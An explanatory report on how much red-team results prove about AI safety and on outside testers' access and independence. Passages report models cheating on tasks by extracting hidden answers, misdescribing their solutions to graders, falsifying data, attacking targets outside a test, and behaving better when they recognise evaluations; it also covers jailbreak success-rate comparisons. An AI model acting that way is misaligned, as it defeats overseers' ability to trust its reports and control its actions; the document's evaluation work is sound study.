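Suppose a red team puts the virus question to a model in 520 different wordings and never gets a usable answer. The model may be safe, or it may fail so rarely that it got through 520 attempts by luck. Simple statistics can show how well a test of this size separates the two, assuming the attempts are independent (one result doesn't help predict the next), resemble what real attackers would do, and are graded correctly. All three assumptions tend to fail in practice, but even when they hold, a clean result is often weak evidence of safety.

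### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, its chance of getting through n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n attempts with no failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. For 520 attempts the limit is about 0.6%, or one failure in 174.

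That may be good enough for rude language, but it provides very little assurance about rare and catastrophic harms. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to the virus question once in 100,000 requests. It would pass a test of 520 attempts 99.5% of the time, so a pass barely distinguishes it from a model that never gives the answer. Yet if people sent it a million such requests, it would give the answer about ten times. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 300,000 clean attempts.

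### How far a clean result should change minds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. For a clean result, it is the chance that a worse model would produce that result divided by the chance that a better model would. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is the worse kind by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence for the better model.

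Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to red teaming. For a clean result over n prompts, the ratio is

[(1 − worse rate) / (1 − better rate)]^n.

A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to about 44%. Kaur works at a security company, APIsec, but the algebra is short enough to check by hand.

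The table shows how quickly the evidence from a clean result weakens as failures become rarer. In each row, the better model fails half as often as the worse one. The last column gives the number of prompts needed to keep the chance of "false certification", a clean result from a model with the worse failure rate, below 5%.

| Worse model's failure rate | A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the worse rate by | One failure in 520 multiplies them by | Prompts needed to hold false certification below 5% |
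|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 | 299,572 |

Kaur uses the first row to argue against people who call safety benchmarks worthless. If the concern is a 1% failure rate, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers its probability from 50% to about 7%, and 299 prompts are enough to meet the false certification standard. That standard is fairly loose, since a model that fails 0.5% of the time would still pass a 299-prompt test about 22% of the time.

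The ratio of 0.77 also depends on comparing two rates that are close together. If the rates were 1% and 0.1%, a clean result on 520 prompts would multiply the odds of the worse rate by about 0.009, which is very strong evidence against that rate. For rare harms, though, a clean result is weak evidence whichever rates we compare. Even if we compare one failure in 10,000 with none ever, the ratio is 0.95.

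How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. The regulator should approve the model only once the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 100. If a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, this takes 915 prompts without a failure when the unsafe model fails 1% of the time, and 92,097 when it fails 0.01% of the time.

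### What one failure proves

A confirmed failure proves that the model can fail in that way, as when an expert verifies that it answered the virus question correctly and the team can get the answer again. No number of refusals proves that it can't, since the next wording might work. The main doubt about a found failure is whether it is real. If the check wrongly confirms one in 50 harmless answers, a confirmed failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by up to 50.

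A single failure is much weaker evidence of how often the model fails, and it can even count in the model's favour. In the table's first row, one failure in 520 multiplies the odds of the worse rate by 0.15, because a model that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times. Both a clean result and a single failure are therefore evidence for the better model in this case, and Kaur calculates that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence.

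What a failure proves also depends on which safeguards were on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's model would help someone evade screening, with the separate biological filters disabled. An early variant rarely refused. Every variant with full production safeguards refused throughout, so the failure showed that one layer of protection was weak, but not that customers could get the same help.

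After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the behaviour SecureBio had found. It is weaker evidence that the variant would refuse requests that look different, because OpenAI made the change knowing how the model had failed.

### Attacks that can't tell safe models from unsafe ones

A skilled team can get far more evidence from a few attempts than a fixed list of prompts can from thousands, but only if its attacks distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur's formula also covers this case, with the team's chances of success against an unsafe model and a safe one replacing the two failure rates.

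Suppose a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it doesn't succeed against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.11 times what they were. If the test were instead a fixed list of prompts, and unsafe models failed 0.1% of the time and safe models 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much.

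Now suppose the team would succeed against 90% of models, dangerous or not. This could happen if it counted any accurate paragraph about viruses as a success, even one from a school textbook. Both a success and a failure then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither is evidence about whether the model is dangerous. A company that reports only a 90% attack success rate hasn't shown which kind of team it has.

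A company can estimate a red team's chance of success against an unsafe model by having the team attack a model the company already knows is unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the resulting success rate. The chance of success against a safe model is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that the model is safe.

An expert who carries out an adaptive attack by sending 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has completed one trial in this calculation. A second trial requires a fresh start by a different person who doesn't know what the first one learned. A company that counts the messages as 100 independent trials greatly exaggerates its evidence.

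### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published attack success rates often measure different things, even though they share a name. A model with a rate of 2% may therefore not be safer than one with a rate of 40%.

The number of tries matters most. Small chances add up, as they do in elicitation, so an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of working at least once in 100 independent tries. Two testers could therefore correctly report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same attack on the same model.

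Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a well-known comparison of two jailbreaking methods that reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each harmful request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. The second got only one response. If each try has even a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one, so the comparison doesn't establish that the first method is better.

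Chouldechova and colleagues then tried using no jailbreak at all. Another study had put 160 plain requests to an older Meta model once each and reported a success rate of 31%. They sent the same requests 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers more, and at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88%, and many had scored below 60%. The two groups used different graders, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but repeating a plain request seems to have worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak.

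You can't always use the average success rate for one number of tries to calculate the rate for another. A 1% success rate on a single try might mean that every request has a 1% chance of working, or that one request in 100 always works and the others never do. After 100 tries at each request, about 63% of requests would have worked at least once in the first case, and still 1% in the second.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two results for prompt injection. In OpenAI's own test, the model resisted 99.79% of individual attacks. In a test by Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario. If each of OpenAI's attacks had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed is about 3%. The number of attempts therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks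 and the set-up.

Some requests in a test may not be harmful, and a model that answers them helpfully gets a bad safety score for behaving well. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, the list of forbidden requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. The list also had ten requests about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case.

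Two models' rates are comparable if testers use the same attacks, number of tries and definition of success, and if the grader is equally accurate for both. Gray Swan's comparison comes much closer to meeting these conditions because it used the same set of attacks on both models. It found rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even then, small samples can mislead. Kaur calculates that reliably telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts each, a test would detect the difference only 23% of the time.

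### Related prompts and real use

Test designers often write one request and then reword it many times. If a model refuses the first version, it will probably refuse most of the others, so 520 prompts contain less information than the number suggests. A standard correction for such groups is

effective number of prompts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With groups of ten and a ρ of only 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 274, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1.1% instead of 0.6%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, but the limit does get worse when prompts are related.

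Sampling several answers to each prompt can also make a failure rate hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts, with five answers sampled for each. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users receive individual answers. The failure rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one bad answer, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

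A clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test, however many prompts it includes. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of the real users weren't attacking anything, so this doesn't show that the tests are bad at imitating attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

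The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI builds some of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. To approximate real use more closely, it simulated how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Both models had the same tasks, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from what customers do, so the comparison is better evidence of risk inside the company than of risk in customers' use.

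### When the grader is wrong

An automated grader can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the average result as

reported rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate)).

In one of their examples, two models both fail half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. The reported failure rates are still 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. For the second model, these figures imply that the grader catches 90% of real failures but also flags 30% of harmless answers.

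False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of harmless answers. The reported failure rate will be about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten flagged answers will be harmless. A company can remove most of this error by having people check the flagged answers.

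Failures the grader misses are harder to correct because nobody has a reason to look at them. If the grader catches only half of the harmful answers, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result on 520 prompts doubles, from about 0.6% to 1.2%. For the virus question, a grader without enough knowledge of biology might miss the one answer that matters.

What should count as a success can also be unclear. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol handles long software tasks. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and scored the cheating.

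Human checks can go wrong too. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming cases in which a grader had accused Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's explanations made the accusations look mistaken. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions and the grader had been right.

### When the model recognises the test

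A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Across random pairs of one test record and one real one, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best within its family. These results show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer.

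Recent system cards report how often a model's reasoning mentions, unprompted, that it may be under evaluation. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. One setting lower, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding tasks, it was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

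Counting such mentions can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports internal signs of this unspoken awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*.

Apollo's results show that a large sample is not enough to make a low failure rate strong evidence of alignment. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Yet Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

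Models probably don't recognise tests at random. Tests of the most extreme behaviour are often the most artificial, since testers can't let a model carry out a real attack. If a model recognises every test of that kind and behaves well in all of them, even a million clean runs show nothing about what it would do if it didn't recognise the test. Random recognition would matter less. A model that recognised a random half of its tests, and always behaved well in those, would in effect have faced half as many tests, so the upper limit on its failure rate after a clean result would only double.

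Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after the company excluded every task where either model had mentioned being tested. But when peralice added one line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, but it suggests that findings about older models may not hold for the newest ones.

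A failure can also be weaker evidence when the model recognizes a test, since it may have misbehaved because it thought nothing was real. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that influenced it. It would be risky to dismiss the failures for that reason, because other companies' models have called a real environment simulated and then attacked something in it.

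### What a system card can claim

The best-supported claims in a system card are reports of what testers got a model to do under stated conditions. The institute's 60 runs support the claim that Astra will attack outside targets in a realistic simulation, regardless of what it would do elsewhere.

A clean result supports an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the kind of attempt the testers made. OpenAI's monitor assigns a higher severity level to misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan, and it flagged no such case in Astra's 54,218 simulated tasks. By the rule of three, the rate on tasks like these is probably below one in 18,000, if the monitor would have caught such behaviour and the model wasn't behaving more cautiously than usual.

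A claim that a new model is safer than the last one needs a fair comparison, and it holds only for the situations tested. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's "most aligned" and cites a test in which it went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card explains that this test used two planted services during unusually hard hacking challenges, and so provides "limited evidence about other tasks". The result supports a claim of great improvement in that situation, but the announcement uses it to support a broader claim.

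No feasible number of clean attempts can support the claim that a model will never cause a rare catastrophe. Kaur recommends that companies stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and rely on other kinds of evidence. For the virus question, learning that a helpful-only model still doesn't know the answer after serious elicitation would be more useful than collecting another thousand refusals.

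## Access and independence of outside testers

Outside testers need a helpful-only version of a model to find out whether it really lacks the answer to the virus question, and only the company can supply one. They therefore depend on the company whose model they are checking, and the terms of their access affect how useful their results are.

Access is what testers can see and do, and for how long. Independence depends on who pays them, who chooses their methods and who controls publication. A company's own red team has excellent access but almost no independence, while a student with an ordinary account is fully independent but sees only what any customer sees.

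### What testers can see and do

An ordinary account gives testers the model with all its safeguards on. A company can give them deeper access by turning off its filters, and deeper still by supplying a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers who can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, may find statements that the exchange is probably a test. Access to the model's internal calculations can reveal signs that it is treating the exchange as a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one.

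A tester who has read the company's earlier results can avoid repeating the same tests, and an employee may mention a weakness that the documents omit. Testers also need time because they usually have to adapt their methods to a new model, which is hard to do in the three days that Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra.

### Four dimensions of independence

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute judges the independence of outside testers by their institutional affiliation, methodological autonomy, access autonomy and publication freedom. Affiliation covers ties between tester and company. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute asked companies about their financial and governance ties to testers and whether testers depend on them commercially. Methodological autonomy means testers choose what to test and how, and publication freedom means they can report what they find.

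Access autonomy is harder to define because it combines the two ideas. The term is most useful if it means that testers can use their access without the company steering or watching them. A tester might have a helpful-only model for three weeks and still lack this freedom if the company records every prompt. The company could train the model on those prompts, and the tester's next attempt would then partly measure that training.

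The index's reviewers say that payment limits testers' independence at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both companies state that payment never depends on the results, and many testers could not afford to work unpaid. Still, a tester on a flat fee has a reason to please a company that might hire it again. Refusing the fee only partly solves this, because an unpaid tester also needs the company's permission to test again. Freedom to publish unfavourable findings probably matters more than payment, because without it the public may never learn what the tester found.

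### What the EU's code of practice requires

Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the EU's code of practice set terms for external evaluators. As the institute summarises them, companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, the code's term for the large-scale harms it covers. The evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The company must give them:

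- adequate access, for example to the model's internal calculations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information, such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results;
- enough time;
- other resources, such as computing power, staff and engineering support.

The company also may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission, because it might otherwise learn what the tests contain.

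A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if it can't secure any after reasonable efforts, or if its model is already proven comparably safe.

The exception for comparable safety makes sense for minor updates, since retesting a nearly identical model would waste experts' time. But a model's behaviour can change substantially even when its version number barely does, as peralice's comparison of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests.

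The other exception depends on how many qualified evaluators there are. Apollo Research tested recent models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, while SecureBio and the security firm Irregular each worked for both OpenAI and Meta. If a few groups do most of the testing, a small developer could honestly report that none was available. A company that started looking a week before release would have a much weaker excuse.

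These terms are more specific about access than about independence. The institute's summary has no rule on who may pay the evaluators or who decides what they publish, so a company could meet every term in it and still withhold the full findings from the public.

### What companies offered their testers in 2026

The table condenses the institute's Summer 2026 grading sheet for the four companies that named outside testers.

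| Company and model | Named testers | Longest continuous access | Least restricted version supplied | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not specified | Pre-release checkpoints, with full chain of thought for alignment tests | Not specified | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, METR, and the US and UK government institutes | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only | Offered to all; some decline | Pre-release findings need approval |
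| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Safety filters off | Yes | Company publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Not specified | Helpful-only | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI discloses the most, including some unflattering details. It lists METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular appear only on its list of testers without governance ties, so three of its six named testers may depend on its business to some extent. (METR's work was not directly on GPT-5.5.)

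OpenAI also gave the UK institute prototype safeguards and unpublished information about them, such as the design of its monitoring system. Nasr and colleagues want human red teamers to have this kind of knowledge.

Google DeepMind's testers worked without the filters that apply while a model is running, but the model could still refuse requests because of its training. The testers may have had to use part of their two or three weeks getting past these refusals. Google DeepMind has a clearer privacy rule than OpenAI, since it doesn't log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers unless the testers agree to share them. OpenAI deletes such data on request where technically feasible.

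OpenAI lets outside testers publish freely about tests they run on the released model, but their pre-release findings fall under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system card, though it lets testers check the facts. Some findings, including some from the government institutes, stay private because the testers prefer it. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its summaries.

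Meta lists the most testers, but the grading sheet contains almost nothing about their independence. One of them, Scale AI, tested whether Muse Spark resists harmful requests. Meta acquired a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, so Scale AI was not independent of Meta, though its work may have been excellent.

### What changed since the 2025 edition

The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition covered older models, so some differences may reflect the model more than the company's policy. Google DeepMind did not name its testers then, but it had given one of them three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has since become more open about who tests its models but gives them less time. Meta previously mentioned no outside testers and now mentions eight. Anthropic had used Apollo Research and the UK institute for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the newer sheet names only the UK institute.

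OpenAI's terms for outside testers hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 grading sheets. In both, the longest access lasted two to three weeks and included a helpful-only model, and pre-release findings needed the company's approval. The 2025 sheet also listed Gray Swan and FAR.AI, whose work the 2026 sheet omits.

Generous terms for outside testers do little good if the tests are shallow or the company can drop them at will. The companies with the most generous terms in 2025 reported no outside testing in 2026. In 2025, xAI reported giving testers more than five weeks of access to a helpful-only model, but did not name them. In 2026 it did not answer the survey, and its system card didn't specify any outside testing. Z.ai had offered a helpful-only model, unlimited queries and freedom to publish without approval. Its tester, an academy under a Chinese government ministry, looked at "general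 safety issues". Z.ai commissioned no outside testing for its next assessed model.

### OpenAI's embedded testers

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* called for the same access as an employee, partly because tests of finished models come too late to catch problems that arise during development. The attack on Hugging Face had already made the idea urgent, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic promised to set up a programme for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

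OpenAI soon set out seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One of them gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four groups in its pilot.

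The four groups have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to keep them under control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and will set its own priorities within its agreed access. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since the work may make the models safer but adds little outside scrutiny.

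Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for outside testers. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The AI Safety Index found no independent review of a company's evaluations anywhere in the industry, and this pilot comes close to one. The staff can read selected unpublished tests, many transcripts and raw chains of thought, and can use at least one model that OpenAI has kept internal. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

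Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable concerns, but a company could also use its veto to keep out a critic.

The two most important limits on publication are that OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, and that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that such a model routinely deceived its overseers, the public would not learn this from the report. The unredacted findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside OpenAI's management would know.

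Apollo Research will publish two reports. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee told Apollo Research, for example, that a monitoring system had failed for a week, Apollo Research could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo Research established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo Research could report the refusal.

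Critics argue that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can talk freely only to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it.

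OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors get "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking.

The critics are right about the promise. The restriction on conversations also affects the quality of the work, since assessors who have to request everything can miss information they didn't think to ask for. An employee could mention it in passing, but is less likely to if the company must first approve the conversation. Access to Slack is harder to judge, because Slack presumably contains a lot of private material unrelated to safety. Even so, the pilot gives these groups much more access than two or three weeks with a nearly finished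 model would.

The most encouraging term, which both Apollo Research and Transluce secured, lets them explain publicly the limits on their work. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Ordinary system cards rarely include this information.

### The dispute over the UK institute

A tester can be independent of a company and still lose access for political reasons. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which had typically tested models before release, would not get to test these. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

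The companies appear to have been following a request from the White House, which wanted US authorities to test the models first. Neither company responded to Kelly's questions, so it is unclear whether they had other reasons. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

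The security argument has some force, since a model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed them. It justifies letting US testers go first, but not releasing the models to the public before British testers have seen them, since a later release would have left time for both. Outsiders also had little way to judge the American tests. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the US government had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September.

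The Trump administration soon reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in October by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which would have been very difficult without OpenAI's help.

The episode shows how easily voluntary access can be lost. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two governments as voluntary, and a company can suspend such an agreement whenever it or its government wishes. The risk is greater when a company relies on one outside tester, as Anthropic appears to have done for Opus 4.7.

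### Deep access or freedom to publish

Suppose one group of testers gets a helpful-only model, internal documents and a month to work, but the company can withhold their report. Another group has only the public product but may publish anything. The first group is clearly more useful to the company, which can fix the flaws they find even if nobody else hears about them. It is less obvious which group is more useful to outsiders.

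In an invented example, the group with deep access finds a serious flaw in 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while the group with public access finds one in 30% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. In this example, different groups' results are also independent of one another, and the company always publishes favourable reports and always withholds unfavourable ones. The table shows how an outsider who initially thinks the model is 50% likely to be unsafe should revise that probability.

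| What the outsider learns | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The only deep-access test found no serious flaw | 18% |
| The company commissioned three deep-access tests but published only one report, a favourable one | 93% |
| A deep-access test took place, but the company published nothing | 89% |
| The public-access test found no serious flaw | 42% |
| The public-access test found a serious flaw | 86% |

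The company's veto over publication does no harm in the first row if outsiders know that only one test took place. A favourable report is then as informative as it would be if the company had to publish everything. The veto is harmful when outsiders don't know how many tests there were. If three groups test an unsafe model, there is a 49% chance that at least one finds nothing serious, and the company can publish only that group's report. Outsiders who thought that report came from the only test would put the probability that the model is unsafe at 18%. If they knew that the company had withheld two others, they would put it at 93%.

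A company that wants credit for deep-access testing should therefore disclose every test it commissions, even if it keeps the results private. Unpublished results from a known test would then be a warning sign, though usually a weaker one than the 89% suggests, since some reports stay private for security reasons or because a government prefers it.

Outside testers often have some freedom to publish their findings, but not full freedom. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers learned the conclusion but could not properly check the reasoning. NPR reports that the conclusion caused concern in the field. METR has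 also published weaknesses it found in OpenAI's internal monitoring. These cases show that testers with deep access can publish unwelcome findings if they negotiate the right to do so.

If testers with deep access cannot publish their findings, a group with only public access is the better check on a careless company, because the company cannot hide what the group finds. But if the group finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe. A careful company that wants to show its model is safe needs to give testers deep access and let them publish.

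### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Researchers with public access can publish freely only if they can test a model without losing their accounts or being sued. A company's software can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks a dangerous question about viruses from an attacker who asks the same question. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of suspension or legal reprisal discourages good-faith research. They also argued that companies' own access programmes were not an adequate substitute for independent research access, partly because these are not independent of the companies' interests.

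"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two protections for outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend the researcher's account for such work.

Attackers could pose as researchers to gain these protections. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted outside bodies such as universities could vet applicants, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Neither protection requires a company to turn off its filters, so an impostor who asked the virus question would still have to get past them. Some impostors would, however, keep their accounts for longer and could make more attempts. That risk seems acceptable for most harms, but for biological weapons a company could reasonably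 insist on vetting people first.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends standard reports for flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone a flaw affects. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others.

Some companies offer outside researchers limited protection. OpenAI's 2024 bug bounty rules promised safe harbour for vulnerability research that followed the company's guidelines. Meta offers protection to researchers who act in good faith and comply fully with its terms, but its AI bounty covers only privacy and security issues. xAI's programme explicitly excludes model behaviour, so it does not cover someone who jailbreaks Grok to study its safeguards, even though that is red teaming in the ordinary sense.

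Bounties that do cover jailbreaks may restrict publication instead. Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign a confidentiality agreement, though they may disclose that it exists and that they took part. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 put all prompts, answers and findings under a similar agreement. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, and its exact wording may need to stay private for longer. A permanent ban on revealing that the safeguards failed is much harder to justify. Google lets researchers decide when to disclose a flaw, but it expects advance notice and may withhold the reward if disclosure puts users in immediate danger.

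## When testing happens and how often it is repeated

Testers can report only on the version they attacked, even if they have deep access and may publish everything. Companies keep changing their models and the products around them, so the results go out of date. If a red team fails to get the virus answer from a model in March, that is weaker evidence of how the same model will respond in September, when it may be able to search scientific papers and read much longer documents.

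A one-off check is a single round of testing on one version of a model, usually just before release. A programme is a planned series of rounds during training, before employees start using the model, before release and after release. It also specifies which changes trigger extra rounds.

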